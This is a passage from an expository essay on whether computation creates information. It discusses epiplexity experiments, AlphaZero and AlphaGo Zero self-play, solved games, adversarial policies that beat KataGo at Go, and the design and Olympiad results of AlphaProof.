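Here H is the time-bounded entropy for observers that run in polynomial time, ε is the tiny margin by which the generator can be detected, and c is a constant.

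Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, since the seed determines the output. For an observer with limited time, the same output has nearly a million bits of entropy, and the computation created almost all of them. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so these figures are only an illustration. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds and then predict the rest of the output perfectly. At a trillion seeds per second, this could take about 10¹⁹ years.

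However, another of the theorems shows that the output of such a generator has almost no epiplexity, so a time-limited observer can learn practically nothing from the extra bits. Theorem 12 refutes the claim that computation can never create information of any kind, but a defender of the ceiling can reasonably reply that the information created here is noise, not the kind that matters for self-improvement.

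### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computation can also create structure. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule takes eight bits to specify, and there are 256 possible rules.

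Finzi and colleagues started from random rows, ran each of three rules for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data per rule. The first row and the rule determine the final row, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given both is zero for all three rules.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Progress in training |
|---|---|---|---|
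| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly reached the best possible predictions |
| 30 | High | Almost none | None |
| 54 | Medium | High | Slow but continuing |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's state. If the ends of the row are joined, 48 steps just move the pattern 48 places to the right, which a model can learn easily. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing useful. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and the models could learn to predict some of this behaviour. The three rules are equally short and the computations equally long, so neither program length nor the amount of computation alone determines how much there is to learn from the output.

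Another experiment with rule 54 shows that the amount of structure also depends on the observer. One type of model predicted the final row directly, while another worked through the rows in between. With modest computing power, the direct model did better, apparently by learning a growing collection of patterns and collisions, and the measured epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply. The step-by-step model had probably learned the rule itself and now had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly.

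People who think the axioms are the limit can cite this as evidence that the extra structure is only a substitute for missing computing power. That seems right for rule 54. But in chess, no player will have enough computing power to follow the rules through to the end, so every player has to rely on the substitute. Finzi and colleagues present AlphaZero, in which a short program produced megabytes of learned weights, as a case that the older measures can't explain.

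A model may also need skills that the program generating its data never used. In another test, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. The generating program had every cell, but the model had to infer the hidden ones from the part of the result it had already seen. Hiding a few cells raised the measured epiplexity, though the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number hidden. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the culprit first, while a reader has to identify the culprit from the clues.

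### How much the theory establishes

The theorems about pseudorandom generators assume that one-way functions exist. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, and most experts believe it, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

Finzi and colleagues also measured far more structure than they could prove exists. Assuming one-way functions exist, they show that for some sequence of data sources, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. The proof doesn't identify any such source. Unlike Mahoney's logarithm, this one is a lower bound, so real data may contain far more structure, but the evidence that it does is experimental.

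Those experiments can only estimate epiplexity, because nobody can search through every program that meets a time limit. Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks instead. Their quicker method plots a network's prediction error during training and measures the area between this curve and the final error. The estimate is high when the network keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method trains a second network on the output of the first and adds up how much information passes between them. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order. A different kind of network or better training settings could change both estimates.

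Even an exact figure wouldn't show that the structure was worth learning. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training models on the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, the two models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the model trained on the position-first format was much better at judging which side was ahead.

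Later studies found a similar but imperfect connection. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a text collection's epiplexity and a model's average score on seven other tasks, but the comparison covered only five collections. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which used programs to generate training data, higher epiplexity generally went with better predictions of ordinary text later. The measure was less reliable for choosing among similar programs. In two of three searches, the final program led to better predictions than a program from an early round, despite having lower epiplexity.

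## Superhuman play learned from the rules of a game

Board games are the cleanest test of how far a program can get by working out the consequences of what it starts with, because anyone can count the results of a match, whereas estimates of epiplexity depend on the network used to measure it. The rules are the axioms, and perfect play is in their deductive closure. In 2017 and 2018, Google DeepMind presented two programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, that started from random play and became stronger than any human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

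### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe AlphaZero as a neural network combined with a search. The network takes a position s and makes two guesses:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each move, and v is the expected result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start at random, so p and v are useless at first.

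To choose a move, the program explores possible continuations from the current position, 800 of them per move during training. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. T is the sum of N over all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a position it hasn't seen before, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there.

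Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. After 100 tries, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.1, and B 20 times with an average of 0.3. If c is 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 10/81 ≈ 0.21 and B scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/21 ≈ 0.35, so the search tries B next. If B continues to do well, it might receive 80% of the tries by the end, in which case the search will have corrected the network's guess.

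The program plays both sides of each game, choosing moves in proportion to the number of tries. At the end, the rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the share of tries each move received and the sum covers all the moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The first term pulls the predicted result toward the actual one. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices, so in the example it would raise B from 10% toward 80%. The next search starts from better guesses, and the loop repeats.

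Early in training, the only reliable information comes from finished games and from positions so close to the end that the search can reach a result. Once the network can judge those positions, the search becomes useful a few moves earlier. Knowledge can therefore spread backward from the end of the game, as it does when a program lists every won position, except that the network's judgments are estimates rather than proofs.

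AlphaZero has the same two parts into which Dietterich divided the chess grandmaster, with the network as the store of patterns.

### From random moves to the strongest players

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

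AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | Won 61% of games |

The training times are short because Google DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 16 to train the networks. A single TPU would have taken about five years to generate the chess games.

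In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero's neural network was slow to evaluate each position, but it more than made up for this by reducing the number of positions AlphaZero had to search. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time, when it searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. PRODIGY and Soar slowed down as they stored more rules, but AlphaZero avoided this problem because a network of fixed size takes the same time to evaluate a position however much it has learned.

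AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are forced capture sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, even though following a ladder requires little more than looking ahead along one line of play.

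### What people supplied

AlphaZero was given a perfect simulator of the game, not just a list of rules to read. The simulator could produce the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the program, lists the knowledge it was given. The simulator was the most important item, and the others were inputs for details such as castling rights and repeated positions, and a limit on the length of games.

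The network was designed for games played on grids. It was convolutional, so it looked for the same local patterns all over the board. This suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point, better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on its row. The design still worked for chess, and the final result was almost the same when Silver and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped list of possible moves with a plain list.

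Designers can also exploit the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position. AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to get eight training positions from each one it played. AlphaZero didn't use it and still won most of its games against AlphaGo Zero, so this piece of human knowledge wasn't necessary.

People also had to tune the method. For AlphaGo Zero, an automatic procedure used a network from a preliminary run to choose the search settings. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the learning rate schedule and the amount of random noise that led it to try unlikely moves.

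A poor choice about how to save computing time can do lasting damage. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose designers reduced search in very long endgames and left those positions out of the main training data. The program then often failed to win endgames in which it was ahead, so more games reached the maximum length. For those games, the training target was the program's own estimate of who was winning, not a result determined by the rules. The estimates were unreliable, and training on them made the program worse at finishing games, so still more games reached the limit. Deleting the old games didn't necessarily remove the errors, because the network had already learned from them. In effect, the program was learning partly from its own uncorrected estimates, even though it always had the rules.

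People didn't give AlphaZero any recommended moves or tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Its superhuman play is strong evidence against the version of the outside view that requires human expertise or human data. It doesn't refute the weaker version, which requires only an independent check on results. People also devised the learning method, but they didn't need a new one for each game.

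### Solving a game outright

Instead of learning a guide, a program can derive the best play and prove that it is best. A weak solution, like the one for Othello, does this from the starting position, and a strong solution does it for every position that can arise.

Jonathan Schaeffer and a team at the University of Alberta announced in 2007 that they had weakly solved checkers, showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. According to *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The team built a database of endgames and searched forward from the opening until the search reached it. The website History of Information gives the size of the database as 39 trillion positions and the total work as about 10¹⁴ calculations. That is only one calculation for every five million possible positions in the game.

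A proof can skip so many positions because it has to consider every move for only one player. To prove that Black can force at least a draw, a program needs one good move for Black in each position it reaches and an answer to every reply by White. If each position has b moves and the game lasts d moves, this reduces the number of lines of play from bᵈ to about b^(d/2). For Othello, this cuts roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games to about 10²⁹, and many of those pass through the same positions.

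The Othello proof also relied on guesses to decide where to search. Hiroki Takizawa used an existing program, Edax, to predict the values of positions with 36 empty squares. An algorithm then chose a set of positions that would settle the game if the predictions were right, and a modified version of Edax solved those positions exactly. When a prediction was wrong, the algorithm corrected it and chose more positions to solve, so bad guesses could slow the proof without making it incorrect. *Othello is Solved* reports that the proof took far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted.

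Programs have strongly solved chess endgames by working backward from finished positions, and the resulting tables are called tablebases. A full game starts with 32 pieces, and the tables cover positions with up to seven, about 424 trillion in all. Adding the seventh piece made the total more than 100 times larger.

Chess, shogi and Go are unsolved. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10⁴⁷ positions for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 10¹⁷² for Go.

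| Game | Possible positions | What has been solved |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw from the starting position |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | Draw from the starting position |
| Chess | 10⁴⁷ | Endings with up to seven pieces |
| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | Starting position unsolved |
| Go | 10¹⁷² | Starting position unsolved |

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. It searched 800 continuations per move, so if a game averaged 100 moves, counting both sides, it evaluated about 3.5 trillion positions. That is less than 1% of the number in the seven-piece tablebases, and about one in 10³⁴ of the positions possible in chess. AlphaZero can play a whole game, including the openings that the tablebases don't cover, but its moves aren't guaranteed to be right, as the tablebases' are.

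Checkers has been solved, and no program can do better than a draw against the solution, so the rules themselves are now the limit. No chess or Go program is known to play perfectly, and the rules of those games still determine far more than anyone has worked out.

### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The board can be any size, so Jones could make the game harder in small steps. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at those sizes.

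On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training made up for about 15 times less search during play. A program that examined 450 positions per move could play equally well with 30 after ten times the training, or with two after a hundred times. The tradeoff ends when the search examines only one position. Training happens once, while search is repeated at every move, so extra training takes less computation overall than extra search if the program will play enough games.

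Jones was surprised that compute could be exchanged so easily between training and search during play, having expected search to need much less of it. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

Superhuman play learned from the rules of a game is direct evidence for the search-cost view. The rules stayed the same, and the networks improved by storing the results of past searches in a form that made later searches shorter. AlphaGo Zero's Elo ratings show the contributions of both the network and search. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The network alone, choosing the most probable move without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. With search, the rating was 5,185.

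Jones's best networks matched MoHex on every board size, and on the 9×9 board this took just under three hours of training on one graphics processor. But each additional row and column multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. If that trend continued, an 11×11 board would take about six days on the same processor, and a 19×19 board would take nearly 100,000 years.

Strength increased smoothly with computing power, without jumps that might have indicated a sudden insight. A program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones cautions that the smoothness may be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. However, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later also found regular improvement in Connect Four and Pentago.

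### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Even if AlphaZero has only become faster at finding what the rules imply, it may still contain chess knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

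Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that represented concepts. They kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it and if it contained information absent from human games. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions that illustrated it. Grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then took a second test.

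An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that one grandmaster's score rose from 0% to 42%, and the others' from 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 or 16 puzzles, which would make the smallest improvement a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and some of the improvement might have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

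The result still counts against the claim that a deductive learner gains no knowledge. All four grandmasters scored higher after studying AlphaZero's moves. Under the closure definition they had nothing to learn from it, because the concepts followed from the rules of chess, which they had known since childhood.

### Programs that beat superhuman Go players

A program can be far stronger than any person and still make mistakes that a beginner wouldn't. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play much as AlphaZero had. They trained a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training but had no access to its weights.

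The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, but a simple change to KataGo stopped this. The next one used the "cyclic attack", in which it led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected that it was losing only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. Even with ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of a 50-game match. Yet the adversary was so weak at ordinary Go that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

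KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The new versions soon beat the original adversary, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, along with a stronger defence of their own. In that defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds.

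| KataGo's defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same method, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same method, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

Each row shows an adversary trained to beat that version of KataGo. Training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing used to train its opponent. The defences made some attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but none made it reliable. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and cyclic attacks still worked.

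Another adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 512 positions per move. It did so by inducing KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. KataGo played as if it could capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made that capture illegal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marked the moves the rule forbade.

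The rules already imply that the ring of stones can be captured, so missing axioms can't explain these losses. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain kinds of position, because both sides misjudge them in the same way. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently hadn't reached one.

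The adversaries began with random weights and no human knowledge of Go strategy, so they found KataGo's weakness without any new facts about the game. But finding it required a program with a different goal, which people had to decide to build. This supports a modest version of the outside view, that a learner with a perfect verifier can still need something outside its usual routine to direct its search.

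Self-play can also fail to learn perfect play in much smaller games. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a chocolate bar and eating it along with everything above and to the right. Whoever eats the poisoned corner square loses. As in Nim, a player in a winning position must leave the opponent in a losing one, and a single mistake gives the opponent a winning position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that ordinary AlphaZero failed badly at Chomp, but that a version with an extra training signal based on this pattern succeeded. The losing positions already follow from the rules, so the signal added nothing to the deductive closure, but it helped the program find a pattern it had not learned from wins and losses alone.

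### Conditions that games meet and other subjects may not

The rules of chess and Go limit what AlphaZero can achieve, but they are a poor predictor of how much it can improve. It went from random moves to superhuman play while the rules stayed the same, and Jones found that strength rises steadily with computing power. Games therefore give the search-cost view its clearest support. How far this result applies beyond games depends on three advantages the programs had.

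AlphaZero succeeded partly because it had a fast and exact simulator. The rules of chess are quick to apply, so it could play 44 million games in nine hours, and each simulated game was a real game of chess. If a scientific question required the same number of experiments and each took a day, 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would need about 120 years. A simulation could be faster, but it would be only as reliable as the theory behind it.

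The goal was also fixed. A system that tries to become a better scientist has no comparable score to maximise.

The third advantage was an opponent that improved along with the program. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little from the results. In self-play the two sides are always about equally strong, so the outcome stays uncertain and the program keeps getting useful feedback, although self-play can also give both sides the same blind spot. In mathematics, Lean can check proofs exactly, and AlphaProof learns from it using a loop like AlphaZero's. But a theorem doesn't get easier when the program is weak, so the program may need another source of problems at the right level.

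## How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems from a proof checker

AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's training loop, with the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of chess. In July 2024 it was the main part of the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. AlphaProof began with far more human material than AlphaZero, then improved by training on proofs it found itself.

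### Proof as a game for one player

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that each carry out a step of the proof. After every tactic, Lean displays the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which this display is the position, a tactic is a move, and a proof that Lean accepts is a win. It loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

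Suppose the theorem is that for every whole number n there is a larger prime. A good early move is to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The prover must then show that p is larger than n. If it weren't, p would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide their difference, 1, which is impossible.

A chess player chooses from about 30 legal moves, but a tactic can be any piece of text, including one that defines a new object such as p. AlphaProof's network therefore writes six tactics for each position it examines. Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. The search asks for six more only if

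n ≤ 0.01 × N^0.6

where n is the number of times it has already asked at that position and N is the number of times it has visited the position. By this rule, the second request comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800. At most positions, the search never considers more than six moves, so it depends heavily on the network to suggest a good one.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved. A proof by induction, for example, must show that the first case holds and that each case implies the next. AlphaProof scores a split by its longest branch. A split into two ten-step parts counts as ten steps, but a split into a 19-step part and a one-step part counts as 19. This favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

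The search uses nearly the same formula as AlphaZero's, but the value of a move depends on the estimated number of steps left:

Q = 0.99^(steps left − 1)

A position one step from the end of a proof has a value of 1, and a position 50 steps away has a value of about 0.61. When a goal has split into parts, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q so that it tries the part that looks hardest first, because proving the easy parts is no use if the hard one has no proof.

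Theorem proving also has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. But the search is simpler, because AlphaProof never has to commit to a move and can keep exploring one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

### A network that starts with human text

AlphaZero could start from random moves because every legal move leads to another position and every game ends with a result. Random text is almost never a valid tactic, so a random network would hardly ever complete a proof to learn from. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which describes a small open system modelled on AlphaProof, explains that training starts with human data because valid and varied tactics are hard to produce.

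Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter network to predict about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, from which they had removed all Lean code. The network went through this material roughly 50 times. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing a position in a human proof with the tactic that came next. This taught it to write tactics in Lean and to make a first estimate of how many steps a proof still needed. The second stage took only about 10 TPU-days, or one TPU running for ten days.

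### Turning a million problems into 80 million

AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems to start from. Self-play in chess leads from one starting position to many others, but proving one theorem doesn't lead to problems in the rest of mathematics. People had written plenty of problems in ordinary language but very few in Lean.

Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate math problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50. Gemini produced similar reasoning for many of the others. In later rounds, Gemini translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove the new translation equivalent to the existing one. Successful translations became new training examples, so AlphaProof was helping to improve the model that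 supplied its problems. These examples eventually numbered about 70,000.

The translator turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements by producing several versions of each. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's main training. On a test of 50 IMO problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time.

The errors mattered less than this figure suggests. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. If the translator drops the condition that a number is positive, for example, the statement may become false, and finding a counterexample is still useful practice.

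### The main training loop

A program called the matchmaker chose which statements AlphaProof worked on and how much computing it could use. It told AlphaProof to prove the statement half the time and to disprove it the other half. In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues give the weights it used to select statements:

| Record on the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, rarely tried or solved only sometimes | 1 |
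| Repeatedly tried without success | 0.1 |
| Proved many times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The matchmaker therefore concentrated on problems at the edge of AlphaProof's ability, which partly made up for the lack of an evenly matched opponent. The search budget for each attempt started at 250 steps and rose by 17% for each recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000 steps.

When AlphaProof found a proof or disproof, the network trained on its tactics and on the number of steps remaining at each point. Failed attempts didn't contribute to training. To keep the network familiar with human proofs, 10% of the training examples continued to come from mathlib.

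This loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. As training went on, the share of undecided statements fell, and AlphaProof solved more problems from tests it hadn't trained on. It also needed much less search. By the end it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more steps. Lean's axioms stayed the same throughout, so this is the same kind of improvement AlphaZero made in chess. It supports the search-cost view in a subject much broader than a board game.

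The checker has to be sound for such a loop to work, because training rewards any proof it accepts. Kripner and Straka found that the tool they used to run Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs. They fixed the fault and also checked every finished proof separately as ordinary Lean code. Hubert and colleagues ran a similar final check, which confirmed that each proof used only the three axioms built into Lean.

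### Training on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof resumed training after receiving the problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, guided by 791 examples of how to vary a Lean statement. Some variants were simpler or more general, and others were possible lemmas or analogous problems. Gemini then wrote more variants based on the promising ones, over up to 15 rounds, until there were hundreds of thousands.

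A copy of AlphaProof then ran its usual training loop on the original problem and its variants. It could learn from the variants it solved and apply that to harder ones. The variants had to be valid Lean statements, but nobody checked whether they were true or useful. Training on a problem stopped as soon as AlphaProof proved it.

In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) suggested why this might work better than a longer search. Separate searches for a proof normally can't use each other's results, but training makes this possible because the network retains something from every success, including successes on other problems.

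### What more computing achieved

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean. MiniF2F contains mostly school competition problems. The IMO set has 258 past problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam set has 189 from the main US competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | MiniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
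| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO set, 360 times as much search raised AlphaProof's solve rate by about ten percentage points. Test-time training added nearly 15 more, but used 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search. It took 500 TPU-days per problem, or about 129,000 TPU-days for all 258 problems, more than the whole main training loop.

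AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the Putnam set using two TPU-minutes per problem, not counting the compute used to train it. The best earlier result that Hubert and colleagues list is 5.3%, from DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Hubert and colleagues froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO problems appeared, so it couldn't have trained on them. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time training. These included the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed to solve either combinatorics problem.

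A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Gemini also helped with problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as problem 2, which asked for all pairs of numbers with a certain property. Gemini proposed 500 answers to each such problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them, spending up to ten minutes on each. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. The Lean proof of problem 2 proves that (1, 1) is the only pair, but as a reader pointed out in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), it doesn't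 show how anyone would have guessed that answer.

People disagreed about how creative the solutions were. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark them, called one of the program's constructions non-obvious and "very impressive". The blogger lemmata, in *alphaproof and the imo*, thought the problems the program failed to solve were the ones that needed deeper understanding, and wondered whether such systems could only grind out straightforward solutions.

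The results by subject suggest another possible explanation. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved only 20% of past IMO combinatorics problems, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. Only 33% of the translator's combinatorics translations were correct, against 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on. Combinatorics may also be harder to express in Lean, which would make both translation and proof more difficult.

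Later systems have surpassed these results. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) lists two provers that solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. One of them, AxiomProver, solved eight within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system from Google DeepMind, works on open research problems.

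Many of the newer provers are large language models that write a whole proof before Lean checks it. Others, such as the one in *Aristotle* (2025), combine ordinary-language reasoning with a tree search like AlphaProof's. Kripner and Straka say it is still unclear whether small models using a tree search could match large language models with the same amount of computing power.

### Truths or directions for search

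AlphaProof used much more outside input than AlphaZero did:

| Ingredient | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's rules and three axioms | People | Decide what counts as a proof |
| Mathlib | People | Definitions, theorems and examples of tactics |
| 300 billion tokens of text and code | Public sources | General skill with mathematics and code |
| One million problems | People | Topics to practise |
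| 80 million Lean statements | Gemini | Goals to prove or disprove |
| Variants and possible answers | Gemini | Practice for one problem, and guesses |
| Proofs and disproofs | AlphaProof | Most of the data in the main training loop |

A finished proof depends only on what is in the first row. It may cite theorems from mathlib, but those already follow from Lean's rules and axioms. The text, problems and guesses affected which proofs AlphaProof looked for and how quickly it found them. Errors in them could waste search time but couldn't make a false theorem pass the check.

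In this sense, nearly all the outside input guided the search rather than supplying truths. This is good evidence that a program can prove new things without receiving new axioms or facts. But guidance can be necessary in practice, as the two definitions were for the provers tested on Boolos's inference. AlphaProof's starting text may also have included ordinary-language solutions to some past IMO problems, and such a solution could remove most of the work of finding a proof.

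Hubert and colleagues don't report a version trained without human text or problems, so we can't tell from their results how much AlphaProof depended on that material. NanoProof gives a rough idea of what a prover can do with less of it. It trained on 10 billion tokens of text, 258,000 steps from human proofs and about 97,000 problem statements, and solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems when allowed 16 attempts at each. But it also used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing, so having less human material may not be the main reason it scored lower than AlphaProof.

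Since Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original question, the experts who translated the 2024 IMO problems had to judge this themselves. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to express that they still hadn't translated it by the end of the first day.

The definitions people chose also limited which questions AlphaProof could attempt. Mathlib's axioms were strong enough for school geometry, but the library lacked so many of the usual concepts that many Olympiad problems were impractical to state. Hubert and colleagues therefore gave the 2024 geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2, which solved it within 19 seconds of receiving it in a suitable formal language.

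## Whether verifier training takes reasoning models beyond their base models

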